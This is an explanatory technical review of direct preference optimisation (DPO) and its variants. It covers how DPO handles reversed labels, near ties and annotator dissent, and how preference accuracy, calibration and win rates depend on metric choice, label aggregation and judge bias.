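# Comparing DPO variants and preference-aggregation methods on accuracy, label noise and minority preferences

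## What is being compared, and what makes preference feedback ambiguous?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices.

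Those choices are often unreliable. An annotator can click on the wrong answer, two answers can be so alike that the choice means little, and people can simply want different things. Some researchers have changed the DPO loss so that doubtful labels do less damage. Others have changed how they combine several people's choices. Researchers evaluate both approaches on preference accuracy, stability under label noise and retention of minority preferences.

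### How a preference pair comes about

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. The model generates two responses to a prompt, $x$, and a person picks the better one. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winning") and the rejected response $y_l$ (l for "losing").

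Datasets differ in how many people judge each pair of responses and in what judgements they can give. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two datasets that record several judgements per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who can call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference.

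Developers commonly reduce such votes to a majority label, the one that most annotators gave. The published versions of both datasets originally contained only aggregated annotations, and the first release of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement. Much of the evidence about disagreement can therefore be lost before training begins.

### From choices to the DPO loss

To learn from choices, DPO needs an assumption about how people make them. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is as an answer to the prompt, and the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

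$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 0.85 gives about 70%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability.

Two features of the Bradley-Terry model matter for ambiguous feedback. First, it has no outcome for a tie, so every comparison must have a winner (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). Second, it has one reward function for everybody, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the preference homogeneity assumption. The same paper proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of groups that each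 follow a different one.

The next step links rewards to the language model. RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. A number $\beta$ sets the price of straying, which RLHF measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This problem has a known solution,

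$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model's probability for each response and scale it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

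$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the implicit margin, here written $m$:

$$m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

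Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $g(y)$ is the log-probability that a response has gained over the reference model, so $m$ is positive when the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one. The DPO loss is the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a larger $\beta$, the same margin requires a much smaller change to the model.

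Training starts at $m = 0$ because the model and its reference are initially identical. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is about 0.05 for a pair the model already orders as labelled, with $m = 3$, and 0.95 for a pair it orders the other way, with $m = -3$. That is sensible when the labels are right, but a wrong label on a pair the model orders correctly also gets the larger weight, which in this example is about twenty times the smaller one.

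*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes DPO as treating every observed preference as completely reliable. This needs qualifying, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for a person sometimes picking the weaker response. If each pair had many separate votes, the contrary votes would limit the margin $m$. After a majority vote, though, each pair has only one label. The loss for a single label always falls as $m$ grows, and the formula has no term for doubt about that label.

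### Reversed labels, near ties and dissent

A **reversed label** marks the response the annotator thinks is worse as the preferred one, because the annotator misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model such mistakes as random flips, so every label in the dataset has the same chance of being reversed.

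In a **near tie**, the two responses are so close in quality that the label carries little information. In Im and Li's separate model of this case, the label agrees with the true rewards with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l))/\omega\big)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\omega$ sets how uncertain people are. With $\omega = 1$, the label agrees 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. Some developers avoid the problem by discarding such pairs. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's Llama 3 developers, who kept only pairs with a clearly better response for DPO training.

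**Dissent** is a vote that differs from the majority because the voter holds a different preference. Shirali and colleagues represent it with user types, each with its own reward function. Because there is no single correct label, dissenting votes cannot be corrected. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes random variation among annotators from systematic variation, which is the only part a model can learn.

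Work on robust training often runs these together. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, list annotator disagreement, hard-to-distinguish pairs and labelling errors as sources of noise, and then analyse two noise models that both posit one true preference. Cho and colleagues sort labels into clean, flipped and tied, which leaves dissent without a category of its own. (Some papers use "ambiguous" for something else altogether: Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, apply it to identical or similar wording that appears in both responses, which has no bearing on whether the label is right.)

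The omission matters because dissent is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after excluding cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. They attribute most of the divergence to taste, and report that response complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and one case could have several causes. The researchers assigned these causes by reading sampled pairs and agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the shares are imprecise. Still, they are strong evidence against treating all disagreement as noise.

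### One prompt, ten annotators

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses style, personal taste and other considerations in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose ten people, rather than MultiPref's four, judge this pair, and seven vote for the short answer and three for the long one.

The same seven-to-three vote for the short answer could have at least three explanations. All ten people may prefer the short answer, and three of them mixed up the two responses. The ten may hardly see a difference, and most of them picked at random; ten fair coin flips split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. Or seven people may like brevity while three want the considerations spelled out, and all ten would vote the same way again.

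*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that pooled votes, meaning votes with no record of who cast them, reveal a population's overall lean but not its cause. When two explanations predict the same vote shares, any test that uses only pooled votes must be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however large the panel.

Better data can separate the explanations. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking some annotators the same question twice and letting annotators abstain. For a large population that votes 70 to 30, their formulas give these figures:

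| What lies behind the votes | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives two answers | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels: all prefer the short answer, and each vote has a 30% chance of error | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Near tie: each person sees no difference 60% of the time and then picks at random, and otherwise picks the short answer | 42% | 42% | 60% |
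| Dissent: 70% always want the short answer, 30% always want the long one | 42% | 0% | 0% |

Pooled votes can fill only the first column, which does not distinguish the cases. In simulations with 512 pooled votes per question, a rule that used only those votes did little better than chance at deciding whether to remove noise, personalise or ask again. Repeat votes and abstentions together made the decision reliable.

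Saravanan and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated votes, and real annotators could make the results harder to interpret. Someone who misunderstands the instructions will make the same mistake twice and look like a dissenter. An annotator with a weak, wavering preference may never press "abstain", so a near tie looks like a series of careless mistakes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret when panels are small. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post for hateful or offensive content, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person's misreading.

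### Two families of methods, three outcomes

The first family consists of losses that handle doubtful labels differently from standard DPO. They use the labels as given but change how strongly each one affects the model, for example by softening every label slightly or by giving less weight to pairs whose label conflicts with the model's own margin. The second family consists of rules for combining several people's votes. For the necklace pair, a majority label records the short answer simply as the winner, while a soft label records 0.7. Other rules require information about which group each voter belongs to.

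The comparisons in both families come down to three outcomes:

- **Preference accuracy** is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the response that the label favours.
- **Stability under label noise** is how well a method keeps its performance when experimenters deliberately reverse some of the training labels.
- **Retention of minority preferences** is how far the trained model still reflects or serves the preferences of people outside the majority.

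A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a model always favours the short necklace answer. Its accuracy on that pair is 100% against the majority label, 70% against the ten individual votes, and zero against the votes of the three people who wanted the longer answer.

Stability can conflict with retention in the same way. A loss that discounts three contrary votes in ten works as intended if those votes were mistakes, but it suppresses the preferences of three people if they were real disagreement. Pooled votes don't show which is the case. A test with deliberately reversed labels will not expose this problem, because the experimenter knows that the added contrary labels are wrong. A method that preserves every contrary vote will preserve the mistakes too.

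Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this in separate reward models, trained either on majority labels or on all the individual votes. The models separated the two responses about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed. These were not DPO models, so the result applies to DPO only by analogy, but the Bradley-Terry versions rest on the same assumption about choices. Cho and colleagues offer more direct but rather weak evidence that a modified DPO loss can register disagreement. On MultiPref, their method's average weight for "tie", on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are tiny, and a higher tie weight makes the loss favor a smaller margin whether the annotators were indifferent or firmly opposed.

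## How is preference accuracy measured, and against whose labels?

Researchers measure preference accuracy by using a rule to decide which of two responses a model favours, then checking that choice against a label. They use three rules, and a model can pass by one and fail by another on the same pair. The labels depend on who gave them and how the researchers combined several votes into one label.

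### Three rules for one model

**Implicit-reward accuracy** is the share of test pairs on which the implicit margin $m$ is positive, meaning that the chosen response has gained more log-probability relative to the reference model than the rejected one. **Ranking accuracy** is the share of test pairs on which the trained model itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. **Win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a rival model's. It uses newly generated answers instead of the recorded responses.

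Suppose that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| Trained model | −46 | −41 | −5 |
| Change | +4 | −1 | +5 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the pair counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the trained model is still $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

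The margin can grow even while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −55 and −50, the margin would again be 0.5. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that many chosen responses become less likely during DPO training, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The first two rules therefore often disagree. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the two orderings agreeing on only about 50% of pairs after DPO training.

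Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two, because a deployed model samples from its own probabilities, not their ratio to a reference model's. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied ties.) Their argument is limited because a log-probability of −46 means a probability of about one in $10^{20}$, so the model will almost never write either of the two recorded responses, whichever it ranks higher.

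Response length also affects ranking accuracy. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer responses get lower values, yet the responses people choose tend to be longer. Dividing by length removes this bias against longer responses, but the score then no longer measures how likely the model is to generate the response.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model can recognise good answers without being able to produce them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on puzzles in which each prompt describes a network of points. The chosen response lists the points in an order that forms a closed tour through all of them, and the rejected response lists them in an order that doesn't. On new networks, implicit-reward accuracy was 99.3%, but the model never wrote a correct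 tour itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

Razin and colleagues also explained why this can happen. They proved that a model can favour every correct answer by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 1, that factor is about 22,000, so if the total probability starts at one in $10^{20}$, the model will still almost never generate a correct answer.

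Implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than separate reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four separate reward models scored between 62% and 70%. These models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Razin and colleagues held the data, loss and starting model fixed, and concluded that implicit rewards depend more on a response's exact wording than separate reward models do. Implicit rewards were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but not on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

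Accuracy figures are hard to compare when they are calculated by different rules. *AgenticGen* (2026), a system that generates video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The second figure is implicit-reward accuracy, but the first comes from the likelihoods of the model before DPO. If that earlier model is the reference, as it usually is, its implicit margin is zero on every pair, so it cannot have a meaningful implicit-reward accuracy. Reporting ranking accuracy for both models would have made the figures comparable.

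### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of four models widely used in 2024: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. The models scored below 60% on most common preference datasets.

To find out how much better they could have done, the team calculated an idealised ranking accuracy, the score of a model that had optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly on the true vote shares. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefers the chosen response, perfect training gives

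$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the example above, the reference model makes the rejected response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the preferred one, and $1/\beta$ is 10. A 75:25 vote for the preferred response multiplies its odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, enough to reverse the ranking. A 70:30 vote multiplies them by only about 4,800, so even the ideal model still ranks the rejected response higher. Low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that training failed, because the reference model's initial preference can outweigh a modest majority.

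This explains only a small part of the shortfall. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following prompts, the four models scored 40% to 42%, while their median idealised accuracies over a range of $\beta$ values were 93% to 99%. With probabilities adjusted for length, the models scored 53% to 54%, and the medians were 73% to 98%. The gaps between actual and idealised accuracy run from 19 to 59 percentage points.

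This standard is strict, though, because the ideal model has learned the vote share on the test pairs themselves, while the training data of many real models is undocumented. The calculation also treats a unanimous vote by a few people as near certainty, which raises the ideal model's score.

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues looks at the training pairs themselves, which avoids the problem of unseen test data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. In the Pythia run they present in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order had switched to the right order by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order.

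They also proved that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the example $\beta c = 1$, so the loss must fall from 0.69, where every pair starts, to 0.31. The example pair has reached 0.47. By then its weight in each update has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, and it keeps dropping as the margin grows.

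DPO's updates weaken once the model improves on its reference, even if the ranking is still wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction, and it can affect many pairs. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, a Llama 3 8B reference model still ranked the rejected response higher on about 45% of them, even after preference training.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. For the example pair, the margin in the loss becomes $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$, and the weight rises from 0.38 to 0.62. In one run with Llama 3 8B, HyPO reached a ranking accuracy of 60.4%, 4.5 points above DPO's 55.9%, so the 2024 finding still broadly holds for plain DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO trains the model more strongly towards the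 wrong answer than DPO would.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, drew the opposite conclusion from the 2024 results. Their loss gives less weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, and it achieved higher win rates than DPO. A version that gave those pairs more weight did worse than DPO. The two proposals define wrong pairs differently, so they conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues use the implicit margin, under which the example pair is correct, while Yuan and colleagues use the model's probabilities, under which it is wrong.

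DPO can also rank responses in the wrong order because some pairs are compared more often than others in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The toy model has a single adjustable number, so it can raise the first response only by lowering the second. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%, which put the second, the best one, last. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best response ranked first, at 48%. Real models are far more flexible, so the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

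A better ranking may not produce better answers either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

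*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar mismatch for separate reward models used in reinforcement learning. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test set, correlated negatively with how much the language model improved when trained with that reward model. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted this improvement better.

### Two limits on measured accuracy

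Even a model with flawless judgement cannot score 100% against individual votes when people disagree. Its best fixed choice on any pair is the majority's, which matches only the majority's share of the votes. Suppose half the test pairs split 95:5 and half split 60:40. The highest possible agreement with single votes is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 77.5\%.$$

The highest achievable accuracy depends on how the labels are made. If each label is the majority vote of three randomly drawn people, the best possible expected score on the same pairs is 82%, because three people reproduce a 60:40 majority only 65% of the time. If each label is the true majority preference of the whole population, it is 100%. An accuracy of 75% could therefore be close to the best possible or mediocre, depending on how many votes determine each label.

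*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphics, reports two accuracy benchmarks beside its results. The first is a typical rater's accuracy, 74.1%. The second is 76.7%, which assumes full marks on pairs with a clear majority and half marks on closely split ones. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect.

That warning is useful, but the figures are not strict limits, because a model could in principle predict the panel's majority better than a typical member does. The estimate for a typical rater is also inflated on close calls, because the formula includes the rater's own vote in the majority. For a 3–2 split, it gives 60%, while comparing each rater with the other four would give 30%, with half credit for a 2–2 tie.

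Wrong test labels impose a different limit. If a share $\eta$ of the labels has been flipped at random, a true accuracy $A$ shows up as

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\eta)A + \eta(1-A).$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a measured accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. The model loses credit for correct answers on flipped pairs and gains some for mistakes that match a flipped label. Measured differences between methods also shrink, to $1-2\eta$ times their true size, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels flipped, so a true lead of five points appears as three.

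The formula depends on the model's mistakes being unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. Annotators who overrate long answers could teach a model to do the same. If that model were wrong on exactly the 20% of pairs with wrong labels, its true accuracy would be 80%, but its measured accuracy would be 100%. If its mistakes all fell on correctly labelled pairs instead, its measured accuracy would be 60%.

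The two limits are hard to separate in real data, where disagreement comes from both errors and differences of opinion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tried to estimate such a ceiling for emotion labels and found that the result changed substantially with the statistical estimator used.

### Scoring the predicted vote share

Matching a 60:40 majority raises a model's accuracy as much as matching a 95:5 majority, regardless of the model's confidence. Calibration scores compare the model's predicted vote share, $q$, with the actual share, $p$. For a DPO model, $q$ is the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(m)$, which is 62% for the example's margin of 0.5.

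The **Brier score** is the squared difference $(q-p)^2$, averaged over all pairs. **Log loss** is the average of

$$-\big[p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\big].$$

Brier score and log loss, for which lower is better, penalise overconfidence on disputed pairs, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose labels split 60:40 on a pair, and one model predicts 60% for the majority's response while another predicts 95%. Both models favour that response, so their accuracy is the same. The first has a Brier score of 0 and a log loss of 0.67, while the second has a Brier score of 0.12 and a log loss of 1.23.

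*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that, in the long run, a model does best under both the Brier score and the log score by reporting the true vote share (up to a small cut-off at the extremes for the log score). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to reproduce the division of votes rather than predict the winner, so it uses the Brier score instead of accuracy.

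Small panels also add noise to calibration scores. If four people vote on a question that divides the population 60:40, a model that correctly predicts the 60:40 split still has an expected Brier score of 0.06, because the observed share varies from panel to panel. This error affects every model tested on the same votes, so their scores remain comparable, but Brier scores from datasets with different panel sizes are not directly comparable.

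The choice of metric can change which method looks best. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared DPO variants on how well their implicit margins tracked the strength of each preference, using differences in UltraFeedback scores as the ground truth. One variant had the best accuracy, about eight points ahead of the nearest baseline. Another was less accurate, but its margins correlated more closely with preference strength. The more accurate variant gained accuracy on weak preferences but got more of the strong ones wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the weak preferences are meaningful, which accuracy alone cannot show.

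Models' scores also match human judgements least closely on disputed pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) correlated models' scores with human scores on 500 pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the correlation was 0.43 on the full set and 0.25 on the 60% of pairs with the most disagreement. For one reward model, it fell from 0.25 to 0.11 on the most disputed 65%. Some decline is expected because the average human score is a less stable target when annotators disagree.

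### Whose labels are the answer key?

The vote share depends on who votes. MultiPref allows a direct test because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of its 10,461 comparisons, which cover answers from six models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups' labels. It also uses MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes, in which the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts both rated 292 items.

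With two annotators per pool, there is often no majority. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half of the expert labels depend on a rule for resolving disagreements. Jha avoided such rules in his main result by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. Experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels (a tie counts as a label) on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On the 246 comparable MT-Bench items, the authors and the experts gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

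A model that reproduced the crowd's label on each of those 2,885 comparisons would therefore match the experts on only 76.4%, and these are the comparisons on which each pool was sure of itself. Including the rest makes the result depend on the tie-breaking rule:

| Treatment of a pool whose annotators disagree (MultiPref) | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
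| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer response A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, even though the votes are the same. If every split becomes a tie, a pool has a winner only when its two annotators agree, so the first two rows count the same reversals, about 265, out of 2,885 comparisons in the first row and 10,461 in the second.

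These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because two pairs of annotators drawn from the same population would also sometimes reach opposite unanimous verdicts. On questions that divide people 60:40, with no ties allowed, this would happen in 43% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous. Distinguishing a difference between the pools from ordinary variation would require comparing crowdworkers with other crowdworkers in the same way. Whatever the cause, a different set of annotators produces different labels to measure accuracy against.

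Model rankings were more stable. Both pools put MultiPref's six models in the same order, and the two pools on MT-Bench also agreed on the order of their models. Jha attributes much of this to the wide spacing between the models. Switching pools moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points (one standard deviation). He estimates that switching would change the order of at least two models in 28% of cases with six models and 86% of cases with ten. Published DPO variants are often only a point or two apart, so switching pools could change their order too.

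People can also find several answers acceptable when the label records only one winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. For example, a question about Malaysian independence has two defensible answers, 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Twenty participants judged responses to 107 prompts. For each prompt, three people rated each of three responses as acceptable or not, and could accept all or none.

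On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. On these prompts, a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard at least one other response with majority support. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, so a tie-breaking rule picked the winner. Responses in position A won on 57 prompts and those in position C on only 14, although majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73.

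Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they rated. If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% alone is therefore no evidence that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. The written justifications are better evidence, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrative examples.

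The study shows that many of the losing answers are acceptable. When such an answer becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, DPO trains the model to make it less likely relative to the chosen one, and an accuracy test counts the model as wrong for favouring it. A forced-choice format hides the fact that the rejected response was acceptable, because annotators must pick a winner even when they would have been happy with either response.

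Preference accuracy is sometimes measured against a model's labels instead of human ones. GPT-4 labeled the responses in UltraFeedback, so the ranking accuracies of 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO measure agreement with GPT-4.

### Who judges a win rate?

Win rates usually depend on a language model as well, and its verdicts can change with the order of the responses and the required output format. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the responses in each order. Swapping the order reversed the models' verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the comparisons. Researchers can reduce this bias by running both orders. When one judge had to give its verdict as a bare number, it agreed with the verdict it gave in a short structured record on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons, and almost all the reversals went in the same direction.

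All three judges agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to label noise, but withdrew the explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd. He leaves the cause open. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

Length is a well-known source of bias, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark reports both a raw win rate and one corrected for length. The correction can change which method ranks higher. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, DPO had a raw win rate of 49.2%, against 46.4% for SimPO, a variant without a reference model. After the correction, SimPO led 52.1% to 50.4%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two methods tied at 47.5% before the correction, and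 SimPO led by 5.5 points after it.

A win rate also combines many qualities in one number. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, asked their judge about factual accuracy, safety, conciseness and other qualities separately. They suggest that high overall win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style or brevity instead of correctness. They report a win-tie rate, which counts answers that are at least as good as a reference answer, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary win rate. They checked the judge against experts on 1,920 question-response pairs and found 98.4% agreement on safety and 84.8% on proactivity, meaning whether a refusal offers a constructive alternative.

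Even win rates on the same benchmark can differ widely between papers. Liu et al. and Yuan et al. both trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Liu et al. report a win rate of 16.4%, while Yuan et al. report 7.9%. The two runs differed in details such as the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The 8.5-point gap between them is larger than HyPO's 6-point lead over DPO in Yuan et al.'s table.

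## How do the variants treat a label that may be wrong?

DPO makes a large update when a label contradicts the model, and the variants change that update. Some limit the margin a label can produce, one corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels, some give less weight to suspicious pairs or discard them, and two train partly on the opposite label.

One measure for comparing the variants is a pair's **gradient weight**, which is how strongly the pair pushes its own margin upward in one update. A negative weight pushes the margin down. For DPO, the weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so it is 0.95 at a margin of −3.

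The second measure is the margin at which training would settle on the necklace pair if 70% of the pooled votes favoured the short answer. This calculation assumes an unconstrained model, one that can change this pair's margin without affecting any other pair. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a vote for the short answer, so that a vote for the long answer costs $\ell(-m)$. DPO then minimises

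$$0.7\,\ell(m) + 0.3\,\ell(-m).$$

The slope of this sum is $\sigma(m) - 0.7$, so the DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at a margin of $m = \text{logit}(0.7) \approx 0.85$, where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If training uses only the majority label, the loss is just $\ell(m)$, which has no minimum at any finite margin.

### Losses that limit the margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives every label a finite target. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write its loss as

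$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

IPO doesn't model labelling errors or need the Bradley-Terry model. Its target for the log-ratio difference, $m/\beta$, is $1/(2\beta)$. Votes for the long answer have a target of $-1/(2\beta)$ instead, so on 70:30 votes the difference settles at the weighted average, $0.4/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 2, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities grows by a factor of about 7, compared with about 4,800 for DPO.

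IPO's finite target stops the model from becoming overconfident about a label it has already learned, but IPO pulls harder on a suspect label the more the model contradicts it. Its gradient weight is $1 - 2m$, where $m$ is the margin. The weight is 1 at the start of training and 7 at a margin of −3, and it has no upper limit, whereas DPO's weight never exceeds 1.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It softens each label accordingly:

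$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This is label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. Its average loss is the same as that of DPO trained with a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flipped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 70:30 vote becomes $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$, and the margin settles at $\text{logit}(0.66) = 0.66$. A pair with a single label now has a finite optimal margin too, at 2.20.

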